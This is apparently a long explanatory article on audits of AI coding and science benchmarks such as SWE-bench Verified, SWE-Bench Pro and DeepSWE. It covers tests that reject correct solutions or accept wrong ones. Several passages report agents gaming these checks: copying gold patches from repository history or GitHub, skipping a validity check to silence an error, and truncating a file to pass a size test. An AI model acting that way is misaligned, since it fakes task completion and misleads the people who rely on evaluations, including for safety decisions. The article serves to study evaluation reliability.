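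The labels also depend on the library versions, which the builders fixed in October 2025. Someone may later publish a module under an invented name, and a model that knows a newer version of a library may use a method that the container lacks. Updating the containers and running the pairs again would show which labels had changed, without more human review. For CoSQA+, a rerun would only repeat the chosen interpretation of each ambiguous query. Human reviewers would do better to list the reasonable meanings of such a query before an agent writes a test for each.

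## SWE-bench Verified: what three expert reviews per task left in

Programmers fixing bugs in open-source projects wrote the tests in SWE-bench to show that their fixes worked, without knowing they were contributing to a benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, later collected these fixes automatically. No agent drafted any part of the tasks, and 93 developers reviewed those that became SWE-bench Verified. Even so, some of its tests fail correct programs, and others pass wrong ones.

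### Tasks made from finished repairs

On GitHub, users report problems as "issues", and developers submit fixes as pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

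The model under test receives the issue and the project as it was before the fix, but not the new tests. Its solution must pass the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, without breaking others that already passed. In 60% of the tasks, only one test had to change from failing to passing.

The issue serves as the requirement, but its author described a problem, often before anyone had decided how to solve it. The developer wrote the tests later, for one particular solution. The tests may therefore depend on later decisions that the issue doesn't mention.

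In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to retire the setting. A model that made the setting work instead would fail their test, which requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the setting will disappear.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such tasks. The 93 developers knew Python but not necessarily the projects, and they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. For each of the 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three reviewers separately read the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 3. The levels, paraphrased from OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, were:

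| Severity | Is the issue well specified? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the goal is clear | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but one sensible reading | Most would, but some unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and the goal is unclear | Some perfectly reasonable ones may fail |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | The tests are too narrow, too broad or about something else |

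OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers chose a label of 2 or 3 for either question or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged the issue description in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. From the remaining 540 or so, it selected 500, including as many of the longer tasks as possible.

OpenAI accepted that this rule would remove some sound tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

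The instructions asked reviewers to study the tests but not to run them, so they could not detect some faults. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some of these tasks have tests that need network access, for example, and others need conflicting library versions.

### The 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, which focused on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently examined each task, and another team checked any fault an engineer reported.

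| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of functionality that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material fault | 59.4% | 82 |

The most common fault was tests that rely on a new function, variable name or error message that the issue does not mention. Reviewers had instructions in 2024 to look out for such tests.

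A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has this fault. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. Python programmers can note that a value should be text by writing `a: str`, but pyreverse ignored such notes. The issue is a request for them to appear in the diagram, with "a : String" as an example of the output.

The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports at the top. A model can meet the request with a function called `read_type_hint`, or by extending an existing function, but Python then stops at the import line with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'". None of the tests in that file run, so the model fails even if its diagrams are correct. A fairer test would run pyreverse on a small class and check the output for the type.

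The other example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, the answers should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. A model can fix this by checking whether p divides a.

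The original pull request fixed three issues and also extended the function to composite values of p, such as 15. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The task is underspecified, and could be repaired by either adding the other two issues to the description or removing their tests.

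The 2024 reviewers had enough information to notice both faults. The name `get_annotation` is in the test file but not in the issue. The SymPy pull request, which reviewers were instructed to open, lists the three issues it fixes. Because a single objection was enough to discard a task, all three reviewers must have rated each of these tasks 0 or 1 on both questions. For pylint, they may have thought the name was easy to guess, and OpenAI agrees that some models might choose it. OpenAI published the 2024 labels and required a written explanation for each answer, so researchers could check the reviewers' reasoning.

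### What 82 faulty tasks mean for the whole benchmark

If the audit is right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. This is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. If 5% of those were faulty too, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail, so this group should contain far more faulty tasks than a random sample would.

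The numbers also give a rough upper limit on how well the 2024 review worked. OpenAI discarded about 1,160 tasks. If all of them were faulty, the reviewers missed at least 82 of about 1,242 faulty tasks, or 6.6%. The true share must be higher if some of the discarded tasks were sound, as OpenAI expected, or if the unaudited tasks contain more faults. Missing one fault in 15 is respectable for such difficult work. But the missed faults matter more as models improve, because models solve the sound tasks and the faulty ones make up a growing share of the failures.

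A model can sometimes pass a faulty task. The written introduction to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with OpenAI researchers Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, calls more than 60% of the remaining problems "unsolvable". OpenAI itself calls them "extremely difficult or impossible". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed the missing details, or it may have remembered them, since OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen some of its tasks and solutions in training.

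An earlier, lower estimate came from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025). They identified 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They raised the estimate to 10% to allow for faults in tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

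Brand and Denain considered 10% an upper limit because they had judged strictly. For example, they rejected one task because the issue mentioned negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes. OpenAI's minimum is well above 10%. The two audits covered different tasks, and OpenAI's had more reviewers, but neither difference clearly explains the gap. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's analysis, still gives its 5 to 10% range on the benchmark's page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

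### How failed solutions helped the reviewers

When the interviewer suggested that OpenAI could have caught these faults in 2024, Watkins replied that a fault is much easier to find by examining a strong agent's best attempt than "in the abstract". Watkins believed that the engineers in the audit could see the models' solutions.

The pylint task shows why this would help. In 2024, a reviewer saw a gold patch that defined `get_annotation` and a test that imported it. The two matched, so nothing looked wrong. To find the fault, the reviewer had to imagine a different solution and work out whether it would pass the test. With a failed solution from o3, the reviewer sees an error message about a missing name alongside a program that draws the right diagram, and only has to decide whether the issue asked for that name.

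Repeated attempts provide further evidence. If a model writes many different solutions and they all fail at the same import line, the test is probably at fault, whereas if they fail in many different ways, the task may just be hard. The failures also show reviewers where to look, which helps when a careful review requires learning how part of a large project works. Glaese called the three reviews per task necessary and added that "maybe we should have done more".

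The audit can't show how much the failed solutions contributed, because OpenAI also doubled the number of reviewers and selected the tasks differently. The engineers may also have been more willing to fault a test once they knew that a strong model had failed it. OpenAI could have checked this by mixing in some tasks that o3 always solved, without telling the engineers which were which. This would also have revealed overly strict tests that o3 passes because it happens to choose the same names as the original developers.

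METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejections. It asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 AI-written solutions to 27 issues. All 31 had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid solution for only one issue.

Several differences could explain part of the conflict. A sample of 27 is small, and its 95% confidence interval reaches about 19%. The maintainers were deciding whether they would merge the code, which is a higher standard than whether it works, and they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. METR's sample also did not focus on tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly, and wrong code causes a larger share of failures in weaker models. Still, one in 27 is hard to reconcile with 82 in 138. Another group should repeat OpenAI's audit, preferably with the projects' own maintainers.

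### Wrong programs that pass

The 2024 review was mainly designed to catch false rejections. Reviewers rated whether reasonable solutions would pass, but were not asked whether wrong solutions would fail. The only place they could report tests that were easy to cheat was under "other issues".

The review may even have favoured weak tests, since a test that checks little rarely rejects a correct solution. OpenAI presents one SymPy task as a good example. A function called `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the line added to the test checks only the result for that input. A reviewer gave the test the best possible rating and wrote that it would "cover all possible solutions". It accepts every correct solution, but it would also accept a program that handles this input as a special case and still crashes on similar ones.

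Two studies from 2025 measured how often incorrect solutions pass SWE-bench Verified. Both used a model to write additional tests and compared how the gold patch and an agent's solution behaved on them.

In *UTBoost* (June 2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write tests for each task that at least one agent had solved, at about $1.60 per task. When the gold patch and an agent's solution gave different results, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 agent solutions that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

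In one task from seaborn, a charting library, a function that fits a curve to points (x, y) must be changed to handle missing values. The original test covers only data in which both x and y have missing values. One agent's solution removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but fails when only an x value is missing, which is probably common in real data.

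Yu and colleagues also found a fault that no reviewer could have seen in the issue or the tests. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its parser sometimes mistook a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Correcting the parser changed the records of 271 tasks and exposed 79 failures among solutions that had counted as correct. With both corrections, 169 accepted solutions turned out to be wrong, and 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank. The top two agents, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, were now tied at 53.6%.

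Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied all 877 passing solutions from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran the projects' other tests as well, 7.8% of the solutions failed. Finding these errors required no new tests and very little human judgement.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write tests on which a solution and the gold patch would behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the solutions. A difference does not prove that a solution is wrong, so they inspected 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 22 solutions wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

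One of the wrong solutions was for a bug in SymPy's `Point2D`, which represents a point on a plane. When automatic evaluation was off, `Point2D` mistook real coordinates for imaginary ones and rejected them. The agent stopped the error by skipping the check in that mode, so `Point2D` accepted imaginary coordinates as well.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing solutions were wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 wrong solutions and added those that only the existing tests had caught. Counting these solutions as correct had raised the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 6.2 in the paper's abstract. The estimate leaves out the 51 undecided cases, so the real figure could be considerably higher.

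The undecided cases suggest that the 2024 review let through some unclear issues. Wang and colleagues could not judge these solutions because the issues did not specify how the program should behave. In one, saving a matplotlib chart to a file caused an error because the chart's canvas could not be saved. The agent's solution left the canvas empty when the chart was loaded again, while the gold patch kept it available. The issue does not mention what should happen to the canvas. Three reviewers had still found the description clear enough, perhaps because no one notices such a gap until they see two plausible solutions that behave differently.

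Adding a test that requires the canvas to be available wouldn't fix such a task unless the builder also changed the description. The test alone would replace a possible false acceptance with a likely false rejection.

The same problem complicates a larger study from March 2026. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues had models write faulty solutions that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. They strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions (19.8%) that had previously passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

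Models also looked for new tests that were too closely tied to the gold patch and loosened them, but some of the rejections may still be unfair. In the study's main example, the issue is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The gold patch first converts the password to text, and a new test checks this by supplying a password that is not text. This test rejects 25 solutions that had passed the original test. The issue summary that Yu and colleagues print does not mention such passwords, so a reviewer has to decide whether a competent developer should have expected them.

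## SWE-Bench Pro: engineers and agents judging the same tasks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the benchmark. In the audit, software engineers and a largely automated pipeline judged the same 286 tasks. Both found most of the tasks broken, but the engineers cited weak tests more than twice as often as the pipeline did.

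### How Scale AI built the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Scale AI published 731 of them, from 11 open-source projects, and kept the rest private. As in SWE-bench, the tasks come from changes developers had already made. The team looked for consecutive versions of a project where the later version fixed a bug or added a feature. They then separated the new tests from the rest of the change, which became the gold patch. The gold patches are fairly large, averaging 107 lines across four files.

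Most of the human work went into the task descriptions. One developer had described a change only as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". Scale AI's experts expanded this into a full report of what goes wrong when a user imports such a contact, how to reproduce the problem and what should happen instead. For each task, they also listed requirements based on the gold patch and the tests. If the tests call new functions by name, an interface section lists those names. In SWE-bench Verified, such a section would have listed `get_annotation`, which the pylint tests import.

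In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the requirements and interface, and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, although a detailed list of requirements probably also makes the programming easier.

The tests received less attention. Engineers built an environment for each project, and an automatic check ran the tests several times on the gold patch to exclude unreliable ones. People then read the tests that had to change from failing to passing and dropped any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Dropping these tests could reduce false rejections, but because the reviewers did not write new ones, they could not correct for tests that checked too little.

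The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. For example, in a task from NodeBB, which is discussion forum software, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

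Another task's tests enforce a bug. The project flipt has an "is not one of" operator, which should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The test expects false because the developers had implemented the operator wrongly and corrected it only later. The gold patch has the same bug, so it passes. E2EDev's agents risked the same error with faulty websites, but here human developers made it.

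### Two reviews of 286 tasks

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks (39%), which then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could read the project's files, run tests and study how models had failed. Access to the files matters because a task can be fair even if its description omits a detail, as long as the surrounding code makes that detail obvious. A researcher then read the agents' summaries, decided whether the task was broken and labelled the likely faults.

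For the other review, OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's goals, the categories of fault and the difficult cases. Five engineers reviewed each task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Each formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before consulting the pipeline's analysis or the models' transcripts. The engineers then chose a label and a severity rating, and passed disagreements on for further review.

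Both reviews used four categories: over-strict tests, underspecified tasks, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. A misleading description points models towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

| | Agents, with a researcher's final decision | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Low-coverage tests as the main fault, share of all tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

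The engineers' labels overlapped with 74% of the categories that the agent review had assigned. This figure overstates the agreement, because the engineers chose several labels for one task more often than the agent review did. If they had picked two of the four categories at random, they would have matched a single label from the agent review half the time.

"Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet OpenAI counts only 249 as broken. It does not explain why it left out the other 37. The engineers may have considered the faults in those tasks too minor, or disagreed too much for a clear result.

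### Why engineers might notice weak tests more often

The percentages for low-coverage tests correspond to about 69 tasks in the engineers' review and 30 in the agents'. This difference of 39 is nearly as large as the difference in total broken tasks, which is 49. The agents may also have marked some of the 39 as broken, but for another reason.

A likely explanation is that both the filter and the investigator agents studied failed attempts, which expose over-strict tests, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified. When a low-coverage test accepts a wrong program, the attempt is recorded as a success, so a review of failures does not include it.

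The engineers began with the description, the tests and the gold patch. Comparing a gold patch with its tests can reveal code that no test exercises. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's later revision of the benchmark, describes an example from flipt. The task is to add a cache, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. The tests cover only what happens when the cache encounters an error, so a program that never stores anything passes. An engineer can spot the problem without seeing any model's attempt, because the gold patch contains storage functions and no test retrieves a stored value.

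A reviewer who finds an over-strict test may stop looking for missing tests, because the first fault already shows that the task is broken. OpenAI believes the agent review undercounted additional and overlapping faults in this way. Five engineers also bring different experience to a task, while repeated runs of one agent are more likely to share an oversight.

The engineers might have had higher standards. Few real projects test everything, and an experienced developer can nearly always think of another case to test. For a single task, a wrong program that passes the tests would show that they are too weak. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents look for such programs among solutions that models had already submitted.

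Yao and colleagues used an audit agent to examine 4,487 passing solutions from five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, and found that 1,545 of them (34.4%) violated requirements in the task description. The agent breaks each description into individual requirements, compares them with the solution and writes a test for each suspected violation. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the solution fails it. A reviewer agent then rejects any test of behaviour that the description does not request.

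This percentage covers all five benchmarks and counts solutions instead of tasks, so it can't confirm the engineers' 9.4%, but it makes their higher count hard to dismiss as fussiness. It also suggests that agents can find weak tests when assigned to doubt a successful solution. The shortfall in OpenAI's agent review may therefore be due more to where the agents looked than to what they could understand.

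### What the two counts leave open

The agent results in OpenAI's comparison also reflect human judgment, because a researcher made every final decision in the agent review and OpenAI reports only the results after that step. If the agents flagged a weak test and the researcher considered it unimportant, the published figures would look the same as if the agents had missed it.

The engineers' review was not fully independent either. They formed their own view first but saw the pipeline's analysis before assigning labels, and OpenAI does not report what labels they would have assigned without it. Locking their first answers, as *RITE* did, would have avoided this problem. All 286 tasks had also already failed an automatic check, and OpenAI again included no other tasks to test whether this influenced the engineers.

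The engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so nobody knows how many faults it missed. If the filter relied heavily on failed attempts, it would have been especially likely to miss weak tests, and the engineers' 9.4% would be too low for the whole benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 731 tasks, but only for tests that enforce unstated details. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each description and its tests, and a task counted as faulty only if both models flagged it. This gave 258 faulty tasks (35%), more than OpenAI's engineers had found across all four categories. The models rated the fault as mild in 143 of these, for example when a test requires one exact message though several would be reasonable.

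When tested on tasks whose quality was already known, the models had caught 35 of 45 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired for over-strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound tasks. However, all the sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so the false alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown. Some of the 258 are probably faults that OpenAI's filter missed, and others may be details that OpenAI's engineers would have considered fair.

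A higher count of faults is not necessarily more accurate, whether it comes from people or models. When Scale AI revised the benchmark, agents flagged 200 tasks and engineers checked every flag. Dan and colleagues report that the engineers left 45 of the tasks unchanged because the flags were invalid. In 26 of these, the agents had flagged the description for giving away part of the solution. Agents can therefore report too many faults of one type while missing others, and neither error is visible in the total.

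### The withdrawn recommendation

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, a figure between its two counts. As with SWE-bench Verified, it blamed tests that developers had written to confirm one particular change. It retracted its recommendation, advised developers to examine their results carefully and called for experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

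The scores had become hard to interpret. In eight months, the best result on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's engineers had found about 180 tasks whose main fault was something other than low test coverage, and most such faults should make correct programs fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of those 180, by guessing unstated details or by remembering or finding the original code.

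Agents could easily find the gold patch because the tasks' containers held each project's full history, including the patch. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that, in a sample reviewed by the startup Datacurve, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the answer in more than 12% of their attempts, while the GPT models never did. Agents could also find patches online. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied gold patches from GitHub in 351 tasks it had solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked access to the site. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying. A reviewer who reads only the description, the tests and the gold patch has no way to notice that agents can copy the answer.

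These errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses capability measurements to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", as it wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

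False rejections lower a model's score and could lead a company to apply too few safeguards, while false acceptances and copied answers raise the score and could lead the company to apply more than it needs. These errors partly cancel out in the total score, so a plausible percentage can hide many wrong verdicts.

### Datacurve's audit and its rival benchmark

Datacurve published a harsher assessment two months before OpenAI did. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether the solutions were correct. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests gave the wrong verdict in 32% of the trials reviewed. They "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

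The 24% and 8.5% are probably both shares of all trials, since they add up to the reported total, although the wording suggests that the tests rejected 24% of all correct solutions. If 60% of the solutions were correct, for example, the tests would have rejected 40% of the correct ones (24/60) and accepted about 21% of the wrong ones (8.5/40).

The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 trials, because they cover only 30 tasks and one over-strict test can produce up to 30 wrong verdicts. If ten of the tasks had caused all the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks in the benchmark would run from about 19% to 51%. Datacurve's 32% is a share of trials and OpenAI's 30% is a share of tasks, so their similarity is partly a coincidence.

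Datacurve's figures also depend on the judge, because Datacurve counted every disagreement between the judge and the tests as an error in the tests, although the judge may have been wrong. Datacurve's later technical report calls the result disagreement, which is not the same as a true error rate, according to a written summary of Shi (2026), *DeepSWE*, a talk by one of Datacurve's engineers.

Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells training data for coding models and published the audit to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE. On 30 DeepSWE tasks, the same judge found that the tests wrongly rejected solutions at a rate of 1.1% and wrongly accepted them at a rate of 0.3%. These low rates show that the judge doesn't just disagree with tests at random. But DeepSWE's tasks may be easier to judge, and Datacurve chose both the method and the comparison. However, it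 published its data and the models' full attempts, so others can check the verdicts.

DeepSWE resembles what OpenAI later called for. Software engineers, often maintainers of the projects involved, wrote its 113 tasks from scratch. Epoch AI describes its tests as handwritten and aimed at observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation. Its task descriptions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's (2,158 characters compared with 4,614) because they don't need to list the names that the tests import.

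Writing tasks by hand did not prevent all errors. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 reference solutions through their own tests, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first they all failed because Kim's setup was missing a component. After Kim fixed the setup, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment since publication.

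Two weeks later, Datacurve announced in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) that it had corrected outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. Most scores moved by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. The release also changed how the benchmark runs and grades submissions, so the task corrections may not explain the changes in scores.

Yao and colleagues found weak tests in DeepSWE too. In one task, a program has to save compressed snapshots, and a test checks that one compressed file is smaller than another. A model passed the test by cutting off the end of the first file, which made it impossible to decompress, because the test compared only the files' lengths. The engineer who wrote the test probably didn't anticipate this. The example casts some doubt on Datacurve's estimate that DeepSWE's tests accept hardly any wrong programs.

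### Scale AI's revision

Scale AI made some corrections before these audits. In February 2026, it announced in the project notes for *SWE-Bench Pro* that it had removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. No correct program could pass those tests after 2025, even if someone had reviewed them carefully when they were new. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole public set and reported the problems to the project, but received no reply.

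In October, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, the closest thing to an answer. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate but do not dispute it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or removed 66% of the benchmark. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change concerned the environment or the grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite, so the 66% figure does not mean that the same share of the original verdicts were wrong.

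The most common fault in the descriptions was omitting a requirement that the tests enforced. It affected 141 tasks, and the team repaired 119 of them, usually by adding a short statement. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder. Models reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". The team revised the description to say that the program must remove ".app".

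To check each repair prompted by the agents' flags, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a program from the new description. The repair counted only if this program passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check for missing requirements than asking someone to read the description, because an engineer who doesn't know about the ending "Sample.app" can't supply it from memory. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on this work and on checking the agents' flags, about two hours per flagged task.

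The procedure helps much less with weak tests, because the second engineer's correct program passes them anyway. The team also decided not to write new tests. It discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and repaired one by adding a single check. The total of 34 is close to the 30 in OpenAI's agent review and about half the 69 that OpenAI's engineers identified. Agents had again done much of the initial search. Unless Scale AI removed the other tasks for different reasons, some of the weak tests that OpenAI's engineers noticed are probably still in V2.

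Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This is good evidence that few of the tests still reject correct programs, although the model may also remember some solutions from training. The score is not evidence that the tests reject incorrect programs.

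## ScienceAgentBench and BixBench: errors that experts missed and models found

Engineers found more faults than agents did on SWE-Bench Pro, but on two benchmarks of scientific data analysis, language models found faults that experts had overlooked, for less than $15 for 50 tasks. The models also reported many problems that did not need fixing, and someone had to sort through them.

### Four files in one prompt

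Both results come from BenchGuard, a tool that Tu and colleagues released in April 2026. For each task, BenchGuard gives a language model a single prompt containing the instruction (these benchmarks' name for the requirement), the reference program, the grading script and a description of the environment. The model first works out what output the instruction calls for. It then goes through the reference program and the grading script line by line, looking for places where either departs from the instruction. Next, it looks for missing information and problems with the environment, such as a wrong file path. Finally, it merges duplicate findings and writes a report.

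Each finding cites the relevant lines and includes a severity, a confidence score and a suggested repair. The model has instructions to ignore anything an agent could discover by opening the data, such as a column name, and to report only choices that the data cannot reveal, such as an unstated statistical threshold. A few simple checks in ordinary code run alongside the model. The basic audit never runs the reference program or the grading script, so it can find only faults visible in the text. Experts then decide which findings are real.

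### Twelve faults in ScienceAgentBench

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks from 44 published papers in fields such as chemistry and psychology. The model under test writes a Python program that analyses a dataset, and a script checks the output. Graduate students adapted the reference programs from the papers' code and wrote the instructions and grading scripts.

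Nine experts, including professors and senior PhD students, reviewed the tasks, and the team revised 41 instructions and removed three tasks in response. The graduate students then checked tasks that others had written and reran the reference programs, which led them to refine 29 tasks and discard one. BenchGuard still found faults in 12 of the remaining 102 tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

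In one task, the model is instructed to analyse a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference program opens `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. A program that follows the instruction will probably stop with an error, because that file was not supplied. The students could not have found this mismatch by running the reference program, which opens the supplied file and works. They had to compare the two file names.

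Another task asks for a ranked list of drugs, "with one SMILES per line". SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. The grading script looks for drug names instead, such as "Foscarnet", an antiviral. A program therefore fails if it follows the instruction and writes `OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O` for this drug, but can pass if it writes the names.

The experts had little chance of catching the second fault. The paper says they saw the instruction, information about the dataset, the reference program and a scoring guide for human graders, but does not mention the grading script. Their questionnaire asked whether the task was realistic and whether the instruction was an accurate "high-level description" of the program. An expert could answer yes to both questions for the drug task. The review was better suited to judging whether the tasks were good science than whether their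 files agreed.

Tu and colleagues ran the audit with five models. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 faults exactly, the other four models identified seven each, and together they found 11. When the prompt also included a program that an agent had written for the task, the five models found all 12. Failed solutions probably helped OpenAI's engineers in the same way when they audited SWE-bench Verified.

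These figures do not show what share of the benchmark's faults BenchGuard can find, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself. If ScienceAgentBench had 30 faults and the models could detect only these 12, they would still have recovered 100% of the list. Tu and colleagues also report the number of findings for only the 12 faulty tasks, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the models raised on the other 90.

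The benchmark's creators published their repairs in *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026). They revised the instructions for nine tasks (the drug task now asks for names, for example) and corrected the reference programs or results for the other three. With the new instructions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.1%, up from 44.1%, and Codex CLI running GPT-5.2 scored 45.1%, up from 43.1%. These differences of one or two tasks could be ordinary variation between runs. The share of Codex CLI's programs that ran without errors fell slightly. The twelve confirmed faults are worth repairing, but they had barely affected the overall scores.

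### What experts and models found in BixBench

BixBench contains questions about real biological datasets. The model under test runs its own analysis and gives a short answer, which a script or another model compares with the expected one. BixBench has parts similar to those of an executable benchmark, including a reference program for each analysis, though it is not strictly one. According to *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), experts contributed finished analyses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about them, and analysts approved, edited or rejected each question.

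Phylo, a company that makes an AI agent for biologists, later reviewed a sample of the questions with domain experts. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes the resulting set of 50 questions, 17 of which the reviewers had corrected. Tu and colleagues divided these corrections into 24 issues. In 21, the question had left something out, and the other three were errors in the reference analysis.

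This list is a better test than the one from ScienceAgentBench, because the experts compiled it without BenchGuard. The five models together matched 20 of the 24 issues exactly, and 23 if partial matches count. Claude Opus 4.6 was again the best single model, with 13. Another model judged whether each finding matched an issue, and the researchers then checked all the exact matches by hand. When they repeated the comparison with two other models as judges, the totals were 19 and 17.

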